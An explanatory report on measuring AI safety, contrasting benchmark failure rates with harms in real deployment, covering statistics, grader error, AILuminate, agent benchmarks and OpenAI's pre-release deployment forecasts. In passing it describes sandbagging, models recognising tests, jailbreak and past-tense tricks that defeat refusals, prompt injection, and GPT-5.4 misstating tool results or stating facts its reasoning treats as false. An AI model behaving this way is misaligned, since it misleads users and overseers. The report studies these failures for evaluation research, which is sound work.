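# Measuring AI system safety at task level and at deployment level

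## What is measured at each scale

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems to judge how likely they are to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. Most of it now concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or, when a developer connects them to other software, carry out tasks on a computer as agents. Developers test a model before they release it, and governments and independent researchers run their own tests. A test usually produces a number, such as the share of 1,000 prompts that draw a harmful answer. People who must decide whether a system is safe want to know how often and how badly it will hurt anyone once the public uses it, which is harder to measure.

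The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It also reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. With that many users, even a very small probability of harm can matter, and a short test is poorly suited to detecting it.

### Two scales and what lies between them

Task-level measurement tests a model on a fixed set of items, and the tester chooses the prompts, model version, settings and scoring rule. A safety benchmark is a published test of this kind that lets researchers compare models on some unwanted behaviour. A grader, who may be a person or another model, labels each response as a failure or not, and the failure rate is the share of responses labelled as failures. Readers can interpret this rate only if they know which responses it covers. A system that fails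 in 2% of its responses to requests for bomb-making instructions is very different from one that fails in 2% of everything it writes in a day.

Deployment-level measurement covers what a released system does, and what follows from it, across all its real use. The company's logs record what the system does, but the consequences mostly occur elsewhere, such as in people's kitchens, clinics and bank accounts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers monitoring of the system and the components it directly interacts with, and leaves out societal indicators and broad economic trends. That limit is sensible for a report, but it also shows how much of the deployment level lies beyond what a company's engineers would normally monitor.

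The whole product and the person using it fall between the two scales. The model is only the trained program. The product adds instructions (text that the company places ahead of the user's own words), tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests and answers. Any of these can change how often things go wrong. For example, a filter may block an answer that the model alone would have given, and a tool may act on a bad sentence from the model and delete a file. Rao and colleagues point out that models often sit inside larger systems and workflows, which creates cases that benchmarks do not currently measure.

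Safety also depends on the user, who may word a request badly, leave out an important detail, ask again, and believe or reject the answer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides safety evaluations by whether they account for these effects. Its "model safety evaluations" examine only a model's outputs. Its "contextual safety evaluations" examine how the model affects what users do, what they decide and what happens in connected systems. For example, a model evaluation can test whether a model can write a correct laboratory protocol, but a contextual evaluation is needed to test whether the protocol would help someone who wanted to make a weapon. A laboratory study with recruited volunteers can help answer the second question, but it is not a deployment-level evaluation because the researcher still chooses the people and the task.

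### The chain from request to harm

In a simple case of harm, someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, gets a dangerous answer, takes that dose and falls ill. Each step in this sequence has its own rate.

| Link | Term | In a typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| How often people make the risky request | Prevalence | Assumed: the tester chooses the mix of prompts |
| How often the system fails on it | Failure rate | Observed, for the listed prompts |
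| Whether the person acts on the answer | Uptake | Assumed: no user is present |
| What follows if the person does | Severity | Assumed: each failure usually counts the same |
| How much use the system gets | Exposure | Absent |

Prevalence is how often a kind of request or behaviour occurs in real use, per conversation or per response. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, in which sexual content accounts for roughly 6% of queries and self-harm for 0.05%. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on the two subjects would hide this more than hundredfold difference.

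Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could occur, counted in conversations, users or, for a self-driving car, miles. It is the denominator of any deployment rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Such a model produces an average of one harmful output a day, or about 365 a year.

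Severity is how bad the consequence of a failure is, not how often failures happen. It depends partly on whether a person can catch the failure before it takes effect. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) therefore separates the probability of a failure, P(F), from the probability of harm given a failure and a level of automation, P(H|F,A). For example, a person who reads a draft payment order may notice an extra zero, making the failure a near miss, but the same failure costs money if the system sends the payment by itself.

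Safety benchmarks mostly measure the failure rate. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail shares, 68% test isolated single exchanges, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity. They caution that their counts come from manual coding and are better read as trends than as exact figures. Measuring the remaining links generally requires data from outside the benchmarks.

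*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes part of the gap between medical tests and medical use to an unstated assumption that real users give the model all the relevant information in one clean prompt and then follow its advice perfectly. But patients rarely know which of their symptoms is relevant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that static benchmarks, such as tests that stop after one answer, cannot capture harms that build up over sustained interaction between a person and a system.

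A failure rate measured in a test applies only to the prompts tested, as they were worded, and to that version of the model. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, and most tests sample only one or a few answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks* reports that even innocent rewording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The number of dangerous answers a model gives in deployment depends on what people ask it as well as on its failure rate in testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 test prompts about doses of common medicines, and two companies build products on it. One runs a general assistant with 100 million conversations a year, of which 1 in 10,000 includes a question about a dose. If the test rate carries over, the assistant will get 10,000 such questions and give about 10 dangerous answers. The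 other company runs a help line for a chain of pharmacies, with only 10 million conversations a year, but 1 in 20 includes a question about a dose. At the same rate, the help line will get 500,000 such questions and give about 500 dangerous answers, fifty times as many as the assistant.

The figures 10 and 500 count dangerous answers, not harms, because some customers will read the packet before they swallow anything. If 1 in 100 acts on the dangerous answer, the pharmacies have five cases a year; if half do, they have 250. Some of those people will feel sick for an evening, while others will need a hospital. The test doesn't measure how many customers will act on the answer or how sick they will get. The calculation also assumes that customers ask questions the way the testers did, and that the pharmacies' own instructions and filters make no difference.

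### Why one link is easy to count

In a task-level test, the tester chooses the prompts and therefore knows the denominator of the failure rate. If there are 1,000 prompts, the rate is the number of failures divided by 1,000. Another laboratory can run the same prompts on the same model to check the result, or on ten models to rank them. The work often takes only hours. These advantages largely explain why safety claims rely so heavily on task-level tests.

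Almost everything known in a task-level test is unknown at deployment level, beginning with the denominator, which is how much the systems are used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of entries in a public database of AI incidents depends on how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much people use the systems, and how likely anyone is to notice and report a problem. A rise in the count could come from any of these. Self-driving cars are a rare exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also holds records of the miles they drive, so a rate per mile can be calculated. Data on deepfake use are so poor that Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars given to the main deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in.

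*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures by AI agents. It samples public disclosures, so its counts depend on who publishes, and the largest block of records comes from one independent research site. It rarely includes cases where safeguards worked. For these reasons, the paper explicitly does not estimate incidence or prevalence.

Harm also takes time to be reported. In the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average reporting delay was 170 days. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew on four successive releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all between August 2025 and March 2026. Chatbot harms may be reported faster or slower than car crashes, but at that pace of release, with a 170-day delay, the company would often have replaced the model before the harm was reported.

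Even a prompt and complete report of harm would not establish its cause. A person who takes a wrong dose may have got it from a chatbot, a website and a relative. CSET cites a RAND Corporation study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which volunteers planned a hypothetical biological attack with or without a language model. Differences in the volunteers' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to the model was. That study was a controlled exercise with a comparison group, which ordinary use lacks.

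Companies hold much of the evidence privately, including conversation logs and records of near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk* concludes that the most direct way to get proper denominators is to work with the organisations that deploy the systems and use their audit data. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks.

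### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests and how it performs in use. Bengio and colleagues write that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They attribute the problem to three main limitations of current testing.

Many benchmarks do not accurately measure what they claim to measure. A model can use a shortcut to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In experiments, some models have also performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

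A benchmark score, even a sound one, does not reliably predict behaviour in the world. In the report's best example, researchers trained models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. Because the researchers produced this fault on purpose, the result is better evidence that standard benchmarks can fail to detect such a fault than that it is common in products.

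Nobody can foresee every way a system will fail. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that rephrasing a request in the past tense could get around the refusal. A list of test prompts written in advance is unlikely to include every such trick.

A benchmark's failure rate can be higher or lower than the rate in deployment. It will be far higher than in ordinary conversation if the benchmark is made up of hostile prompts, and too low if the benchmark lacks the one phrasing that triggers the failure. Knowing that the two rates differ is therefore not enough to decide whether to adjust the score up or down.

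### Four views and four disputed questions

Some researchers hold that standard task tests remain the best basis for safety claims, because others can repeat them and compare models on them. Williams and colleagues hold that developers can forecast deployment rates before release. They replay the start of real past conversations and let the unreleased model write the next response. A third group argues that researchers must measure safety with the people who use the system, since a model's answer harms no one until somebody does something with it. Others, who borrow from safety engineering, hold that no test is large enough to rule out a rare but grave failure. They ask developers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

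These views differ on four questions. The first is whether anyone can convert a benchmark failure rate into a rate of harm when estimates of the other steps from failure to harm are mostly guesses. The second is whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, now that models increasingly distinguish the two. The third is whether a small sample can predict a failure that occurs once in a million responses. The fourth is whether anyone can count the harm a system does after its public release.

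## The view that standard task tests are the best basis for safety claims

The argument for standard task tests is that they make models comparable, even if a benchmark score doesn't equal a rate of harm. If two laboratories give the same 1,000 prompts to two models and score the answers by the same rule, any difference in the results comes from the models or from chance, and a statistician can estimate the part due to chance. Company logs don't allow this comparison, since one company may receive fewer complaints than another simply because its customers mostly ask about spreadsheets.

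A benchmark also gives its result before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. It shows regressions, which are faults that an update introduces. If a developer retrains a model to write better code and the new version answers requests for malware that the old one refused, rerunning the same prompts will show the change within hours.

Testers can examine situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in deployment. Few people ask a chatbot how to culture a pathogen, and one who succeeded could do serious harm, but a tester can send 500 such requests in an afternoon. A failure is also more informative than a pass, because a model that gives usable instructions in reply to a plain request has a fault, however rarely it appears in ordinary use.

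Official guidance supports a modest version of this view. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, recommends automated tests in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) because evaluators can run them at scale and apply them consistently to different models. The guide deals mainly with tests of ability and leaves out refusal testing, but the argument about scale applies to both. It also describes automated tests as complementary to other methods and particularly valuable as a baseline or screening tool. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar position. NIST introduced its draft guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. NIST expects such tests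 to be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and accepts that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### From a list of hazards to a grade

AILuminate is MLCommons's safety benchmark for general chatbots. MLCommons is a nonprofit that grew out of a project to compare the speed of machine-learning systems. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons grades chatbots.

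The work starts with a written standard that lists 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice, and defines what counts as a violation in each. The result depends on these definitions. For example, a response violates the specialised advice category if it gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer, or presents a dangerous activity as categorically safe. A chatbot that gives the correct dose of a medicine without a disclaimer therefore commits a violation, while one that gives a wrong dose and adds "ask your doctor" may not.

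Writers then compose prompts for each hazard, imagining a user with little or moderate knowledge who is either malicious or vulnerable. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private for the official test, because a developer who had the official prompts could train a model to pass them. The tester sends each prompt by itself and records one response, with no follow-up.

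MLCommons has further trained several language models to grade responses, and together they label each response as violating or not. People rate a small percentage of the responses as a check. MLCommons then calculates the failure rate overall and for each hazard.

The grade comes from comparing this rate with that of a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the results of the two best-performing models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and trained weights anyone can download. The right-hand column below shows what the thresholds would mean on 12,000 prompts, assuming, for illustration, that the reference system gave violating responses to 1% of them.

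| Grade | Threshold | Violations in 12,000 if the reference has 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 181 to 360 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 60 to 180 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 59 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |

Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The others are relative, so a grade of Good means that a chatbot does about as well as good small models. An unchanged chatbot could therefore lose its grade if MLCommons rebuilt the reference from safer models. This is presumably one reason MLCommons requires anyone who quotes a grade to state the benchmark version and the date they looked up the result.

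The English results page lists 15 systems, all from 2024. One is rated Poor, two Fair, eight Good, four Very Good and none Excellent. The most useful entries are for Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B, which MLCommons tested twice each. Both received a Fair through the company's ordinary interface and a Good with a filter on their output. The prompts and scoring were the same each time, so the filter is the most likely cause of the improvement. It would be very hard to learn as much from complaints about two products in use.

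MLCommons warns that its test prompts are artificial, that the results have substantial uncertainty, and that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. Ghosh and colleagues add that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

### The same method for agents

An agent can do harm by acting as well as by writing, so a tester has to provide something for it to act on. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe AgentHarm, a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories such as fraud and cybercrime. The tester gives the agent a request and synthetic tools, 104 in all, which imitate real software without affecting anything outside the test. To complete a task, the agent must use two to eight tools coherently. People wrote a scoring guide for each task, and a language model judges the parts that depend on the meaning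 of a text.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks when asked directly. With a jailbreak template, a standard piece of text designed to get around a model's training to refuse, it completed 73%, and its refusals fell from 49% to 14%. Li and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks on newer models and scored GPT-5.4 as unsafe on 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 6%. These lower rates suggest a large improvement, but the difference is not an exact measure of progress because Li and colleagues used a different sample of tasks and chose their own judge.

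A few lines of ordinary code can grade some agent tests. AgentDojo, another benchmark in the review, measures whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page (prompt injection). The tester can then check a simulated bank account to see whether money has moved. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the review, 28 use rule-based checks like this.

### What 12 failures in 400 can establish

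Suppose a model fails on 12 of 400 items, an observed failure rate of 3%. Another 400 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate.

The Wilson interval is a good choice when failures are few. For a true failure rate p, the share of failures in n independent items varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% interval keeps every value of p that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed share, here written q. Solving that condition for p gives the two ends of the interval:

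(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With q = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Models at the two ends of that range would average 7 and 21 failures on such a test. A result of 12 failures is therefore compatible with two models whose failure rates differ threefold.

Tests with fewer tasks give wider confidence intervals. Li and colleagues, who report Wilson intervals for their 50 AgentHarm tasks, scored GPT-5.4 as unsafe on 4% of them (interval 1% to 13%) and Grok 4.20 as unsafe on 74% (60% to 84%). Fifty tasks are plenty to tell those two models apart, but they cannot distinguish a model at 4% from one at 12%.

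The formula assumes that each item is an independent trial, but benchmark items often aren't, because writers commonly reword one scenario several times. For example, the 440 tasks in the full version of AgentHarm are variations on 110 base tasks. If a model refuses one version of a task, it will probably refuse the others, so the fourth version adds less information than the first.

Statisticians express the loss of precision from grouping items as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If the 400 items are 40 scenarios with ten wordings each, and r is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the items provide about as much information as 108 independent ones. The interval for a 3% failure rate then widens to roughly 1.1% to 8.2%, so a tester who ignores the grouping will overstate the test's precision.

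It also matters which rate the interval describes, a question NIST addresses in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST writes about correct answers, but the distinction applies equally to failures.

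If the tester only wants to know how the model performs on these 400 items, the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers, which the tester can reduce by asking each question many times. If the 400 items represent a larger population of questions, the choice of items adds uncertainty that repetition can't remove. The interval of 1.7% to 5.2% applies to that larger population. NIST found that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, one model is better on the test, but the result is not firm evidence that it would be better on other similar questions.

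Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tested these methods on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, none of which is a safety test. The methods gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set their answers were much less consistent when the same question was repeated. This distinction matters for safety because someone can find and fix a fault that always appears on the same 3% of prompts, while a model that fails 3% of the time on every prompt puts all its users at risk.

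Still, because writers compose benchmark items, the items represent at best the prompts those writers might have written. They are not a random sample of what people ask.

Test results give stronger statistical evidence when they are used to compare models. Suppose model A fails on 12 of the 400 items, and model B fails on the same 12 and 8 more. The models differ on 8 items, and A passes all 8. If neither model were safer, a split that one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. If the testers had used different items for each model, the same gap of 2 percentage points could easily be chance. Using the same items for every model ensures that none gets a harder or easier set by luck, and this is much of the statistical case for benchmarks.

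### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that the grader labels every response correctly. Two numbers describe how well it does. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The rate that the tester observes mixes real failures with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

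Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and the observed failure rate is 3%, the true rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 responses, the grader would catch 102 of about 114 real failures and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,886 acceptable responses. Two thirds of its 300 flags would be false alarms.

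The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the grader's specificity. If specificity is 97%, an observed failure rate of 3% is consistent with no failures at all, and if it is 99%, the true failure rate is about 2.2%. The International Network's guide recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, but the sample needs to be large. If people review 500 acceptable responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 96.4% to 98.9%. The model's true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.1%, even before allowing for the small number of test items.

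Checks in practice can be much smaller. Yu and colleagues built a demonstration benchmark of how chatbots reply to American teenagers in distress, and compared their model grader with an expert on 30 responses. The two agreed exactly on 77% of them, but with so few responses, the grader's overall rate of agreement with the expert could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose the true rate is 10 failures in 100,000 responses. The same grader would catch 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly flag about 2,000 of the other 99,990 responses. The tester would observe a failure rate of about 2%, 200 times the true rate, and fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be real. If specificity changed by 0.1 percentage points between two tests, the number of flags would change by about 100, ten times the number of real failures. People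 can read all the flagged responses and discard the false alarms, but this is slow and would still miss the failure that the grader passed.

Even a perfect chatbot couldn't get AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, from a grader like this, because the grader would flag about 240 of its 12,000 responses and Excellent allows fewer than 12. Comparing systems with a reference doesn't solve the problem either. If a reference system has a true failure rate of 1% and a chatbot has a true rate of 0.3%, the chatbot deserves a Very Good. After false alarms, the observed rates are about 2.9% and 2.3%, a ratio of 0.79, so the chatbot gets a Good. The false alarms leave the two systems in the right order but hide most of the relative difference between them.

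The ranking of models can also be wrong if the grader treats models differently. Li and colleagues list known biases in language models used as judges. These models change their verdicts when the order of the answers is reversed, inflate the scores of long answers by about 15%, and favour their own output by 5% to 7%. In the AgentHarm test, GPT-5.4 judged every model, including itself, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible source of bias.

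### Two reviews of existing benchmarks

A sound method could still produce poor benchmarks, and two reviews from 2026 suggest that it often does.

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by whether anyone had thought of the risk in advance and how well researchers understood it. They found that 170, or 81%, test only predefined, known risks, for example by sending a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of a known kind of risk, often with programs that keep altering a prompt until a version gets past the model's safeguards. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treat as safety problems, and only two look for failures that nobody had expected.

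Most of the 210 benchmarks score by pass or fail. Of the 36 that grade severity, only 14 have a principled basis for their scale, such as an industry standard or earlier research. The others rely on the judgement of their makers or of a language model, or have no stated basis. Fixed data is used in 89% of the benchmarks, which makes results easy to repeat but lets developers train on the test items.

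These counts of published designs give an obscure academic dataset the same weight as a test that every large developer runs, so they describe the field better than they describe the evidence behind any particular safety claim. Concentrating on known risks is also not much of a fault in itself. Car makers crash-test for known kinds of collision, and this makes drivers safer. The problem is treating a pass as evidence about kinds of collision that nobody has tested.

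Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. They searched four databases and the proceedings of major conferences, and included tests that let an agent act, measured safety and gave enough detail for others to repeat them. One author assigned the risk categories, and the team used three language models to check for mistakes. They say this does not replace a second human coder.

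They found that 34 of the 40 benchmarks use sandboxes, isolated settings with simplified tools. Four run real software in sealed containers, one uses live websites, and one uses a language model to imitate the tools. Of the 40, 24 measure safety but not whether the agent can do useful work, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. None of the 40 has had its results checked against data on real incidents.

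Li and colleagues also argue that simpler settings make agents look safer than they are. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. But the two benchmarks use different tasks and agents, so the gap could have other causes. A fair test would run the same tasks in both settings.

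Their own experiment is a bigger problem for the idea of a single safety ranking. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, a second prompt-injection test called InjecAgent, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a business target. They measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm but failed on nearly all of AgentDojo's 250 prompt injections.

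The figure of 0.10 should be treated with caution because 10 of the 11 models with complete results scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could barely rank them. Eleven models is also a small sample for this kind of test. A 100% success rate for attacks on some of the strongest models available is surprising enough that another laboratory should rerun the items, which is possible because the benchmark is published.

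Rankings were more consistent within AgentDojo, where the correlations between rankings in its four well-tested settings, which include banking and travel, ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Vulnerability to prompt injection seems to be a real and fairly stable weakness that has little to do with a willingness to help criminals. If so, each benchmark can be sound, but it is a mistake to call a model "safer" without naming the hazard.

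### The defenders' reply

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these findings and answer that they are faults in how the tests were built. The makers of a fixed test can include long conversations, grade severity, add new prompts each year or use realistic software. AILuminate itself was developed through such repairs. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of version 0.5, released in 2024, found problems that could give people a false sense of safety and recorded them, along with fixes where they had any. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0 to solve them.

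Hidden test items are becoming more common too. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that will test models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme measures general performance, not safety, but the same precaution works for both. AILuminate's split between public and private prompts can also help catch cheating, because a model trained on the public prompts should do noticeably worse on the private ones.

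Progress in fixing these problems has been slow, though. Version 1.0 of AILuminate still uses artificial prompts, single exchanges and a fixed list of hazards. Better design also cannot fill every gap, because benchmark makers need records of real incidents to check their tests against, and companies hold most of those records.

A stronger argument for task tests is that comparing models requires less validity than predicting how often they will fail. With a thermometer that reads three degrees too high, you can't reliably tell whether a child has a fever, but you can still tell which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose model A fails on 1% of a benchmark's items and model B on 3%, and each model's failure rate in real use is its benchmark rate multiplied by some unknown number. If that number is the same for both models, B will fail three times as often as A in use, whatever the number is.

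The argument depends on that condition, which can fail in several ways. One developer may have trained its model on prompts like those in the test, or one model may be better than the other at recognising that it is being tested. The ranking can also reverse if the mix of requests in deployment differs from the mix in the test. Suppose model A fails on 1% of prompts about self-harm and 4% of prompts about fraud, while model B fails on 4% and 2%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, A fails on 2.5% of prompts and B on 3%. In a product where 90% of risky requests concern fraud and the rest concern self-harm, A fails on 3.7% and B on 2.2%.

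The condition is most likely to hold when a developer compares two versions of one model in the same product, since the users, the filters and the mix of requests stay much the same. A rise from 1% to 3% is then a good reason to delay the update. The condition is less likely to hold between models from different companies, whose training and products differ in ways that the tester cannot see. A comparison also cannot show whether the better model is good enough. A pharmacy chain choosing between A and B for its help line needs a forecast of roughly how many dangerous answers its customers would get.

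## The view that deployment rates can be forecast before release

The pharmacy chain can't get its forecast from a benchmark, because the benchmark's writers chose the questions. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI think this choice causes many of the problems with existing tests, since test writers mostly collect prompts they expect to cause failures. If a developer instead draws its test items at random from real conversations, the failure rate in the sample estimates the rate in use, much as a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters estimates a national result.

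An estimate like this can also prove wrong, which its supporters consider an advantage. If a developer forecasts 25 hateful responses per 100,000, it can check the forecast by counting the hateful responses a few weeks after release. A benchmark score of 97% cannot be checked this way because it does not predict what will happen after release. In a forum post about their work, Williams and colleagues wrote that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

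Random sampling also makes it easier to find failures that nobody anticipated, since the team only has to replay enough conversations and recognise the failure when it appears.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service in ChatGPT and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave there. Software removes names and account details from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and the team then picks user messages from them at random. For each message, the team keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest. If a user asked three questions about a lease and the team picked the second, the sample would contain the first question, GPT-5.2's answer and the second question.

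GPT-5.4 then writes the next response in settings as close as possible to those of the live product. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the team is not yet tracking, and the team adds any important ones to its list.

Next the team freezes its graders. Each grader is a set of written instructions that another model follows to recognise one category of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of responses that a grader flags, so 50 flags for hate in 200,000 responses give a forecast of 25 per 100,000.

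After release, the same graders label a random sample of GPT-5.4's real responses. The team compares the actual rates with the forecasts and checks whether the audit missed a new kind of failure. Freezing the graders matters because a grader that became stricter would make the model look worse than forecast.

However, comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release cannot reveal mistakes that the grader makes in both. In GPT-5.4's real use, 15 of the 20 categories that OpenAI tracked had rates below 100 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 acceptable response in 10,000 would add about 10 false alarms per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate, which would partly explain why they agreed. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but they accept that the graders may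 be imperfect.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Roughly 200,000 come from each of the periods when GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in service, and 700,000 come from the period when GPT-5.4 was. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

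The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. It registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release, then made the replay more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit them. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

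The table gives some of the revised forecasts, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
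| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was closer than the old GPT-5.2 rate to GPT-5.4's real rate in the first four rows and further from it in the last three.

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With that error, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

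The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of failure are much more common than others. GPT-5.4 stated invented facts 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any method that gets such differences roughly right will score well. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both. The method should therefore be judged on whether it can predict changes in the rates.

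### Compared with deliberately hard prompts

Before deployment simulation, OpenAI relied partly on a test called Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously drawn bad responses from its models. OpenAI warns that failure rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The rates could still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues checked this for the test's nine categories of harmful content.

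Three releases and nine categories give 27 comparisons. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. Of those four, the simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts were right in two.

Extremism accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. No model failed any hard extremism prompt, so the test showed no change between releases, while the real rate changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18. This is a serious weakness, but it affects only one set of prompts. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, which is little better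 than chance.

The simulation forecasts whether a behaviour will become more or less common by comparing a replay with the new model to a replay with the old one. If the replays make the behaviour look half as common as it is for both models, the forecast direction is still correct. Forecasting the rate itself is harder, because the same error would make the forecast half the true rate.

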